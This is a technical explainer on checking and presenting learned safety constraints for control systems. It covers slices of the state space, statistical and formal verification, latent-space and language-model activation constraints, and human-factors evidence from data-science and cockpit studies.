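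After 3,000 clean runs, this gives 99.97%. The figure is an average over all the samples that could have been drawn. A guarantee about the sample in hand must also account for how much the true safe share varies around that average. Lin and Bansal show that accounting for this variation leads to the same inequality as scenario optimisation, and that the equivalence holds for split conformal prediction in general.

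Neither method can fix a bad network by itself. When Lin and Bansal added no-go zones to the rocket problem and required 99.99% safety, no part of the learned safe set met that requirement. They retrained the network on simulated outcomes and recovered a safe set with a volume of 0.19 on the same scale.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) corrects the learned function by subtracting δ, which makes zero the boundary again without changing any gradients. On a slice of c = −V, the corrected boundary is the contour at −δ. Drawing it alongside the contour at zero shows how much of the safe region the correction removed. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of correction. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, uses conformal prediction to decide when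 a machine should switch from its ordinary controller to the learned safety policy.

A machine can also run such checks while it operates, but only with small samples. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone overtaking an opponent, a problem with 12 inputs. When the drone was outside the region certified in advance, their program drew a ball around the nearest point on that region's edge and simulated 158 states inside it. If any failed, it shrank the ball and tested new samples. Because time was limited, they used ε = 0.1, which means up to a tenth of the certified ball could be unsafe.

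Smith and colleagues also point out that their limits apply to the distribution they sampled from, not to the states the drone encounters in flight. The same is true of the 3/n rule and the results for the cars and the rocket. Lin and Bansal's simulations included no worst-case disturbances, which a tube normally has to cover. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), probabilistic guarantees limit how often violations occur but need not account for the worst case.

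### Proof over a whole box

A neural network verifier can check the worst case. The user supplies a network, a property such as c(x) ≤ τ, and a box defined by a range for every input. The verifier then proves that the property holds at every point in the box, finds a counterexample, or reaches the time limit without an answer.

The leading verifiers combine two techniques, which a tiny network can illustrate. Let c(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and set the threshold at 1.5. The true maximum of c is 1.

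- **Bound propagation** works out the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Both ReLU units lie between 0 and 1, so c is at most 2. This is true but too loose to prove that c stays below 1.5.
- **Branch and bound** splits the problem into parts and computes the limits again. If x is at least 0, the second unit is always 0 and c is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit is always 0 and c is again at most 1. The two halves together prove the property.

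Real verifiers use tighter, sloping bounds, but they may still need an enormous number of splits.

For a learned constraint, the box can include the full range of every hidden input. One can divide a plot into 400 cells and check whether c stays below the threshold at every point in each cell, for every setting of the hidden inputs. The results form a worst-case map that cannot miss a peak between grid points or because a search stopped early. At two minutes per cell, the map takes at most about 13 hours.

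The first well-known test of this approach used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft's state, 300 ReLU units and five outputs, one for each possible turning advisory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. A single check could take seconds or days, and some never finished.

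The annual verification competition still uses these problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, solved 3,164 problems in the 2026 main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. It solved 2,575 in 2025, but the problems were different, so the two totals do not measure progress.

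The competition problems most like a learned constraint come from a set called cersyve, which covers nine control tasks with two to six state inputs. The box is the entire state space. Each network combines a learned safety function with the system's dynamics and control policy. The verifier has to prove that every state the function classifies as safe is within the task's safety limits, and that the system, under those dynamics and that policy, stays in the safe set once it is there.

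These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The DeepReach network for the car with three inputs has three hidden layers of 512 units, or roughly half a million parameters. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the box is tiny, such as small changes to one image, but covering the whole state space is harder. They can run out of time even on small boxes. Given 60,000 problems about image classifiers and 1,000 seconds for each, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% overall and on 14% for one of the networks.

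Verifiers can have bugs too. In 2026, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Five of the 13 tools had none, including those in second and third place. Running two independent verifiers is a sensible precaution for an important property. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

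Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. One remedy is to leave a margin, for example by proving that c stays below τ − 0.001.

Proving that c stays below the threshold shows only that the network classifies the whole box as safe, which is an error if part of the box is dangerous. The property to verify therefore has to come from something other than the network, such as the braking formula. According to that formula, at 20 metres per second every gap shorter than 32.7 metres is unsafe in all the allowed conditions. A verifier can check that the network classifies every such state as unsafe, including combinations that no driver recorded.

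### Which check answers which failure

The costs below are for the examples in this section. A simulated run usually costs much more than one evaluation of the network.

| What goes wrong with the slices | Check | What the check provides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interaction disappears and the slices look flat | Share of variance left to the hidden inputs | The amount of variation the plot omits | 20,000 evaluations |
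| The boundary moves with a hidden input | Boundary spread | The distance it moves over the sampled settings | 330,000 evaluations |
| Someone chose the slices because they looked good | New random samples | An error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | 3,000 runs for a limit of 0.1% |
| The policy seeks out a rare error | Samples from the states the policy visits | The same limit, for that policy only | 3,000 runs after each retraining |
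| The colours have no data behind them | Simulated samples from the off-data region | The same limit, if the simulator is accurate there | 3,000 runs for a limit of 0.1% |
| The anchor hides a dangerous setting or a pocket | Search over the hidden inputs | A state to examine, or weak reassurance | 2 million evaluations |
| A learned tube is too small at values nobody plotted | Scenario optimisation or conformal prediction | A corrected boundary and a limit on the unsafe share | 75,683 runs per round |
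| Even one missed state would be unacceptable | Neural network verifier | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | Seconds to days per property |

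## When the inputs are images or internal activations

So far, every slice has had axes that a person can read, such as speed or friction, but a constraint that works from camera images has no such axes. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* describes a simulated car whose constraint works from colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 brightness values. A slice over two of those values would show how danger changes as two dots in the picture get brighter, and nobody could judge whether the result was right.

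For most such constraints, an encoder first compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent, which the constraint takes as its input. The encoder is usually part of a world model, a network that also predicts how the latent will change after each action. The car's latent has 544 numbers and therefore 147,696 pairs of axes, and none of the numbers has a name. Rotating the whole latent space and undoing the rotation in the next layer would leave the constraint's output for every image unchanged, but every slice over two coordinates would look different.

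Nearly all of such a slice also lies in the off-data region. The car's images depend on three quantities, two for position and one for heading, so their latents lie close to a three-dimensional surface in a 544-dimensional space. A flat plane through a point on that surface normally touches it only there, so even if the anchor is a recorded latent, almost every other point on the slice corresponds to no image. When the car's designers trained the safety value function, a naively chosen latent might likewise have matched no observation, so they began each imagined drive from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps.

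### Slices over simulator variables

The most readable substitute has physical quantities on its axes and uses a simulator to produce the images.

1. Choose two physical quantities, such as the car's two position coordinates, and an anchor for everything else in the scene, including obstacles, lighting and camera.
2. At each grid point, set the simulator to that state and render the image.
3. Encode the image and evaluate c on the latent.
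4. Plot c against the two physical quantities and draw the contour at τ.

A single image doesn't show motion. According to *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), the latent must encode velocities when the robot's own sensors don't supply them, either by combining several time steps or by using a memory. Step 2 then has to include rendering the earlier frames as well. If the network has a memory, the anchor includes the path the car took to get there, because two paths to the same state can produce different latents.

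*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* uses a car that drives at 1 metre per second, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second and must avoid a disc of radius 0.5 metres. If the car heads straight for the centre, it has to start turning about 1 metre away, so the backward reachable tube is much larger than the disc. The researchers trained the world model on 2,000 drives with random steering. They plotted the learned unsafe set over position at headings of 0 and 90 degrees and overlaid the exact boundary from a grid-based solver.

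The learned regions matched the exact ones closely. Over all headings, the image-based function had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a network that received the true position and heading. The image-based function classed fewer unsafe states as safe (about 1.4%, compared with 5.0% for the other network), but it classed more safe states as unsafe (2.7%, compared with 1.0%).

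The same plot can reveal gaps in the world model. When the researchers trained the model only on drives that went straight or turned left, the unsafe region grew to include states from which the car had to turn right. The true region is symmetrical about the direction of travel, so a viewer could spot this error without knowing the exact boundary.

A recorded run can replace the grid when the scene can't be set to arbitrary states. In another of the paper's experiments, a robot arm knocked over two blocks during a 28-step run. When the outputs were plotted against time, the failure classifier switched from safe to unsafe only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the safety value function switched at step 14, when they began to tip.

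### When the axes leave out the danger

A simulator slice is useful only if it varies the quantity that matters, either along an axis or between anchors. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how easily a plot can miss that quantity. They simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity along with two camera images, and only the images showed the block.

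They compared three latent representations. To see which situations each one failed to distinguish, they grouped its similar values into 100 cells and plotted the cells over the ball's position and speed. A cell that crosses the true boundary mixes safe and unsafe states. They also divided each cell into smaller ones by type of action and measured the overlap, the share of safe actions whose smaller cell also contains an unsafe action.

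Position and speed can't show whether a latent contains the block's location, so the researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and action, but the block was in a different place, which made the action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. For each latent, they trained a classifier and set its threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Latent | Overlap | Pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused |
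|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels only | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

A constraint on the world model's own latent would produce almost the same slice wherever the block stood. The overall error rate of 2% doesn't reveal this, because the block caused only a small share of the collisions. Drawing the slice with the block in two different places would expose the problem. The overlap figures depend on the number of cells. With 200 cells, they fall to 84–86% for the first latent and 37% for the third. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

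In the maze, the images showed the block, but the encoder discarded that information. Sometimes the images lack the necessary information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. When it also had an infrared camera, it succeeded every time.

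They also propose a test that needs no plot. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the latent's numbers, fitted to predict a label. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a state is safe, and H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy, which measures how uncertain the probe's predictions remain, then

1 − H(P, Q)/H(Y)

is the share of the uncertainty that the probe removes. It was 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for infrared. Plain accuracy made the two look much closer, at 87% and 97%, because most images showed a safe pan. A low share doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a linear probe can overlook information stored in a more complicated form. The wax figures also come from a test set of only about four recordings.

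A check applied after the encoder cannot recover information the encoder has dropped. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which the latent model is exact and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The physical outcome therefore has to be measured in the simulator or in real trials.

### Lines between recorded examples

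Without a simulator, one can plot the constraint along the line between a recorded safe example and a recorded failure:

z(t) = (1 − t) z_safe + t z_unsafe, with t from 0 to 1.

Both ends of the line from z_0 to z_1 are recorded examples, and the plot shows where the verdict changes between them. A third example z_2 gives a two-dimensional slice, z_0 + s(z_1 − z_0) + t(z_2 − z_0), with recorded examples at three of its corners. The endpoints should differ in only one respect, or the viewer can't tell which difference changed the verdict. Their latents must also differ. In the maze's world model, the two scenes in a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together than scenes from different pairs, so a line between two paired scenes would have almost no length.

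The method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that points between two real latents are meaningful. The midpoint of two photographs of a car is a double exposure with two faint cars. Similarly, if two latents have equal length and point in unrelated directions, nearly at right angles, their midpoint is only about 71% as long as either one, and the encoder may never produce latents that short. The crossing point is easier to trust if a recorded example lies near it.

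The steepness of the curve is a poor guide to how gradually danger rises. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) note that a constraint trained as a classifier tends to saturate on both sides of the boundary and jump in between. They added a penalty that pushes the slope towards a chosen value along straight lines between safe and failed latents. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest change within one time step from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, with a similar F1 score. A gentle slope between a safe and a failed example may therefore come from the penalty, which acts along the line between them.

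### Directions from probes and principal components

A slice can also use directions in the latent space as axes:

z(s, t) = z_0 + s u_1 + t u_2,

where z_0 is a recorded latent and u_1 and u_2 are the directions.

A linear probe can supply a direction whose axis is marked in physical units. If w · z + b predicts the car's distance from an obstacle in metres, moving the latent z by w/|w|² raises the prediction by exactly 1 metre. But the constraint c may depend on distance through other parts of the latent. If c stays flat along w, one should compare its values on recorded examples at different distances before concluding that it does not depend on distance.

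Principal components are the directions in which the recorded latents vary most. Finding them requires no labels, but they are useful here only if what varies most also matters for safety. In the maze latent trained with added safety labels, moving the block changed the latent by about 1% of the typical distance between scenes, or about 0.01% of the squared distance. Principal components are ranked by variance, which is based on squared distance, so the first two would almost certainly miss the block.

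Many published component plots are scatterplots of data projected onto a plane. As with the earlier overlays, a contour drawn on such a plot applies only to points close to the plane, so a distant point can appear on the safe side even though the constraint classifies it as unsafe.

### A constraint on a language model's activations

Language models raise the same problem with text. For each token (a word or part of one), a layer of the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learned a constraint on these states for three models. The hidden states had 4,096 numbers in two of the models and 1,536 in the third. A small encoder turned them into 16,384 features f(h), and the safe set was a polytope in that feature space. In the notation used here,

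c(h) = max over k of [ φ_k · f(h) − ξ_k ], with τ = 0,

where each φ_k and ξ_k define one flat side, or facet.

They did not slice the hidden states. One plot was a heat map of how much each of 50 facets revealed about each of 14 categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. Strong links were more often confined to a single facet with the encoder than without it. However, they divided each category's values by the largest value in that category, so every category has a facet with a score of 1, even if no facet reveals much about it.

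Another plot showed how strongly each facet responded to masking particular words. One facet reacted mainly to bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping. Changing the text and running the model again is the closest equivalent of a simulator slice, because every hidden state then comes from actual text. For images, *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* similarly uses a heat map to show how much replacing each patch of the picture raises the safety value.

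In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found a version that suits plotting much better. They trained a separate constraint for each category, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a model with 9 billion parameters, two facets worked best in 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%.

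With two facets, one can plot φ_1 · f − ξ_1 against φ_2 · f − ξ_2. A sentence is safe exactly when both values are zero or less, so the safe set is the lower left quadrant. These two numbers determine the verdict, so the plot has no hidden inputs. The axes still need names, which a reviewer can find by reading the sentences with the highest values on each axis. With 30 facets there would be 435 such plots, and each would leave out 28 facets.

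The simplification can reduce accuracy. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two facets identified text about child abuse with 83% accuracy, while five facets with random starting directions reached 93%. Uehara and colleagues tested only on text from the dataset they trained on and used no adversarial prompts.

Accuracy on recorded text is also a weak test of how well the constraint classifies other hidden states. Chen and colleagues used their constraint, a polytope, to steer the model by changing each unsafe hidden state until the constraint classed it as safe. For Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier was more accurate than the polytope (97% against 91%), but steering with the classifier left an average attack success rate of about 5%, compared with 0.3% for the polytope. Steering moves hidden states away from the recorded ones, and the classifier may have been less reliable there.

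### Turning boundary points back into images

If the world model has a decoder, which turns latents back into images, a viewer can look at the boundary directly.

1. Start from the latent of a recorded safe example and move it in the direction that raises c until c reaches τ.
2. Decode the result and place the image beside the original.
3. Encode the new image and evaluate c again. If the value has moved far from τ, the image does not represent the boundary point.

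A good result might show a car slightly closer to an obstacle. This assumes that the decoder draws the detail that matters and that the encoder could have produced the latent. A realistic image is poor evidence for the second assumption. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images that never showed a car entering one of two danger zones. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that zone, the decoded images showed the car jumping to a safe place.

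Re-encoding that image would not reveal the error, because the predicted latent was already an ordinary safe one. Seo and colleagues instead trained several networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action, and treated strong disagreement between them as a sign of an unreliable prediction. Decoded images that depend on such predictions need a warning label.

The equivalent of decoding for a language model is letting it continue writing from a hidden state near the boundary. The steering method of Chen and colleagues does this, since it looks for the smallest change that satisfies every facet. Under many attacks, the steered Ministral-8B produced incoherent text, although its score on a standard knowledge test barely changed (63.3% against 63.4%). Real text probably doesn't produce hidden states like the edited ones, and a reviewer can't tell from incoherent text whether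 the boundary is in the right place.

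## Presenting slices to the people who must judge the constraint

An engineer debugging a constraint can redraw a slice in a second, so a badly chosen one wastes little time. An assessor who has to approve the constraint may see only the slices that someone else picked, as images in a document. An operator, such as a driver or a pilot, has only moments to find out how close the machine currently is to the boundary.

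There seems to be no published experiment in which people judge a learned constraint from its slices. The Sliceplorer ratings described earlier are only opinions about tools. The nearest evidence comes from data scientists reading plots of prediction models, people checking written constraints for a simulated robot, and pilots flying with displays of a safe flight envelope.

### Reading plots of a model

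In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use plots to find faults. They planted faults in US census data from 1994, then trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predictions spiked at that age. Eleven data scientists explored a model with one of two popular plotting tools. Only four voiced any doubt about the spike. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of six issues, but they still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

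A follow-up survey asked 197 people with machine learning experience what the axes meant. In plots of a single input, the score axis measured how much the input contributed to the prediction. 1.9% described this axis accurately, 7.5% were partly right, 43% only repeated the axis title, and nearly half were wrong, even though the researchers had given everyone a tutorial. About two thirds still rated the model as ready to deploy, and only 18% gave it a low rating. About half the participants had seen scrambled explanations that presented the least important inputs as the most important. Scrambling lowered their confidence in the model but had no significant effect on the deployment ratings. People with more experience, and people who read the plots more accurately, were less willing to deploy.

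A braking slice should be easier to read, because its values are metres of overshoot. But if a constraint ends in a sigmoid, many viewers will probably read a value of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a crash. To prevent this, the colour bar for a constraint learned from demonstrations should label high values "avoided by the expert".

Even experienced users can struggle with heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes an online study in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals. One format showed them a separate curve for each condition, such as working days and days off, and the other showed them a main curve and a set of heat maps over two inputs.

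| Participants and questions | Correct with labelled curves | Correct with curve and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| All 25, all questions | 54% | 34% |
| The 13 advanced or expert users, all questions | 65% | 31% |
| All 25, how long the hour takes to lower the prediction | 40% | 12% |

The researchers designed the curve format themselves, and they did not counterbalance the order of the two formats, so practice may explain some of the gap. Their heat maps were also harder to use than a slice, because a reader had to add several of them to the main curve to get a prediction, while a slice shows the final value. The study is therefore weak evidence about slices, but it favours drawing the dry and snow boundaries as two labelled lines on one plot over printing two heat maps side by side.

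Participants in the user study of *FINCH*, all highly experienced in machine learning, quickly understood how the tool restricts the data by one input. They all struggled with its view of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it. One participant also thought the word "uncertainty" referred to the model's own predictions. On a slice, a legend such as "recorded states close to this slice" is safer than "confidence".

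### Deciding whether a constraint is right

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), *STL*, set the task closest to an assessor's. They asked 62 people to check constraints for a simulated game of capture the flag on a grid. The constraints were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold and when. Each participant judged 30 cases. A constraint was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win the game by avoiding the opponents and bringing back the flag. Otherwise, the participant had to decide whether no plan could satisfy the constraint or some permitted plan could lose.

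The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the constraints in the study were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They judged most of the valid constraints correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people found one winning plan and stopped looking. Someone viewing a slice can make the same mistake by checking only that a few familiar states are the right colour.

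Participants who knew more about formal methods scored only a little higher, and the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formulas as English text or as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred the text. A developer who asks reviewers which plot they like best may therefore learn little about which one they read correctly.

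People might score better or worse with plots than with formulas, but their tendency to approve probably isn't specific to formulas, given how many people in the census study were ready to deploy a model with planted faults. Siu and colleagues suggest two remedies that they did not test. One is to ask people which of several constraints is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. The other is to show example runs next to the constraint. For the braking car, a reviewer could choose between the learned boundary and a copy shifted by 20 metres, without knowing which is which. If reviewers can't tell them apart, their approval of the learned boundary is weak evidence that it is valid.

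### Envelope displays in the cockpit

A flight envelope is the set of states in which an aircraft can fly safely. It depends on far more inputs than a pilot can watch, so cockpit displays also have to deal with inputs they don't show. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues computed an envelope over airspeed and flight-path angle, the angle at which the aircraft climbs or descends, in *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*. Altitude, flaps, landing gear, ice on the wings and the position of the tail's stabiliser change the envelope's shape. In level flight, the maximum speed fell from 180 metres per second with the stabiliser at zero to 100 with it stuck at 8 degrees.

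Their display reduces the two-dimensional envelope to marks on instruments that pilots already know:

1. A computer estimates from sensor data how the aircraft is currently responding, then recomputes the envelope.
2. It cuts the envelope at the current flight-path angle, which gives the lowest and highest safe airspeeds.
3. It cuts the envelope at the current airspeed, which gives the lowest and highest safe vertical speeds.
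4. If the aircraft is outside the region of steady flight, a cut may contain no safe values at all, so the program first moves the state onto a box inside that region.

Twenty airline pilots, in ten crews, flew difficult approaches in a full-motion simulator with the conventional display and with the new one. The conventional display took its limits from stored tables that did not account for ice. With that display and ice on the wings, six of the ten crews unknowingly passed the actual limits, which included a safety buffer. With the new display, crews lowered the flaps at higher speeds and kept larger margins. The new cockpit also included a predicted flight path and early warnings, so the envelope marks may explain only part of the improvement.

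When the stabiliser was stuck, six crews kept a larger margin with the new display, three kept a smaller one and one hardly changed. Lombaerts and colleagues had not briefed the crews on the fault because they wanted to find out whether the display was intuitive. Only a few pilots worked out why the speed limit had become stricter, and one crew blamed a software error. A display with a moving boundary should therefore name the hidden input that moved it, for example "limit reduced: stabiliser".

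Another approach is to show in advance how a hidden input would move the boundary. Van Geel, Borst and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, added dashed outlines of the envelope at other flap and gear settings. Sixteen pilots flew approaches with and without the outlines. With the outlines, they kept larger speed margins and spent less time below the advised minimum, but strayed further from their target speeds. They also seemed to discover flap and gear failures sooner, although the difference was not statistically significant.

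Other trials have found smaller benefits. In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, De Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues (2023) added envelope limits to the main instrument display for 16 Airbus pilots, who also felt the limits as forces on the control stick. The pilots preferred the new display, but their flying did not clearly improve. In *Aviate, Navigate*, Borst, van Paassen and colleagues (2021) tested nine pilots and found that limits on the main display mostly made no significant difference. A navigation display showing the area the damaged aircraft could still reach generally did help after severe failures. Van Geel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 12 pilots reacted more slowly with a richer envelope display but felt more confident in their decisions.

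All these samples are small. The clearest benefits came with iced wings and severe damage, when the real boundary had moved far from where a pilot would expect it. If the same holds for learned constraints, the most useful slices show conditions where the boundary will surprise the viewer, and another plot of ordinary conditions adds little.

### A fixed set or a display that follows the machine

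The same two cuts work for the braking car. Suppose it is 50 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

| Mark on the display | Dry asphalt, μ = 0.8 | Packed snow, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safe gap at the current speed | 35.5 m | 78.0 m |
| Highest safe speed at the current gap | 24.4 m/s | 15.7 m/s |

The driver doesn't have to find the right slice, because the anchor is always the car's current condition. But each mark assumes that the other input stays where it is. On dry asphalt, a speed of 24 metres per second and a gap of 36 metres are each within the limits shown, but together they are unsafe, because the car needs 48.7 metres to stop from that speed. A small two-dimensional slice with a dot for the car would show this, but the driver would have to look at it for longer.

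A live display also depends on measuring the hidden inputs. If the car drives from asphalt onto snow, the shortest safe gap jumps above the actual gap only when the friction estimate updates, which is too late for a warning. Drawing the snow boundary in advance as a dashed outline when the air is near freezing could help. The display should also show when few recorded states resemble the current one, since the network may be extrapolating just when the driver most needs it.

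An assessor who must approve the constraint before the car is on the road needs a fixed set of slices. The set can include icy conditions that the car has never driven in, whereas a live display covers only conditions that have already occurred. It also lets two assessors discuss the same plots. The fixed set is a poor tool for the driver, who could easily consult the dry slice on a snowy road. The fixed set and the live display can support each other if the car records its full state whenever it comes close to the boundary, because those states make good anchors for the next review.

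### A caption for the braking slice

In the caption to one set of envelopes, Lombaerts and colleagues give the bank and sideslip angles they used and explain that a black triangle marks the aircraft's current state. A slice of a learned constraint needs a longer caption, because the viewer also has to know where the network had data and who picked the slice. The caption below is for an imagined network that has learned the braking formula perfectly.

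> This plot shows the learned braking constraint on dry asphalt only. The axes are speed (0 to 30 m/s) and gap to the obstacle (0 to 150 m). We fixed the hidden inputs at friction 0.8 and reaction time 0.5 s, both from one recorded drive. Colour shows the predicted overshoot in metres, with red for unsafe, and the black line marks the threshold, c = 0, where the car stops exactly at the obstacle. The dots are the 640 recorded states closest to these hidden values (within one standard deviation). None is faster than 27 m/s, so the line beyond that speed is extrapolation. The slice passes through the medoid of the dry-road records. We set this rule before training and drew four slices, all of which appear in this document. At 20 m/s the line is at 35.5 m here, but it moves between 32.7 and 131.9 m as friction varies from 0.2 to 0.9 and reaction time from 0.5 to 1.5 s. The worst case we found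 (friction 0.2, reaction time 1.5 s) turns 37% of this plot from safe to unsafe. We simulated 3,000 new states, drawn at random from those the network permits over these ranges, and none crashed, so the share that would crash is below about 0.1% (95% confidence). We have not verified the network over the full ranges.

The boundary positions and the 37% follow from the formula, while the record counts and the simulated runs are invented. For a constraint learned from demonstrations, the caption would also need to state the regulariser and the budget.

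Most participants in the census study misunderstood the plots even after a tutorial, which is a reason not to rely on the caption alone. The words "dry asphalt only" should also appear inside the plot, next to the line, and the snow boundary should appear as a labelled dashed line. Before asking readers for a verdict, it makes sense to test them. A good question is whether a gap of 50 metres at 20 metres per second is safe when the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. It is not, because the car would need 55.5 metres even on dry asphalt. A reader who answers yes from the plot has missed the reaction time in the caption.

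### Questions for a slice without such a caption

Many slices reach an assessor with only a title and a colour bar. These questions help to recover what is missing.

1. Which colour is dangerous, what do the values measure, and who chose the threshold? If nobody had a reason for the threshold, ask for the contours at two others.
2. What are the values of the hidden inputs? Without them, the slice can't support a verdict about any real situation.
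3. Have those values ever occurred together? If they are averages, ask for the same plot at a recorded state.
4. Where are the nearby training data, and which parts of the boundary have none?
5. Who chose this slice, when, and how many others did they draw?
6. How far does the boundary move under the worst hidden values the machine could meet, and how did anyone find those values?
7. Can the machine measure the hidden inputs that move the boundary? If it can't, the constraint has to be safe for all their plausible values.
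8. Did the plot come from the version of the network that the machine will run?
9. What result would have led the developers to reject the constraint? If they can't name one, they may have been looking only for reasons to approve it.

An assessor with time for only one request should choose a new anchor, preferably a condition that worries the machine's operators, and ask the developers to redraw the slice there. The assessor should sketch where the boundary should be before seeing the result, because it is much easier to justify a boundary after seeing it.
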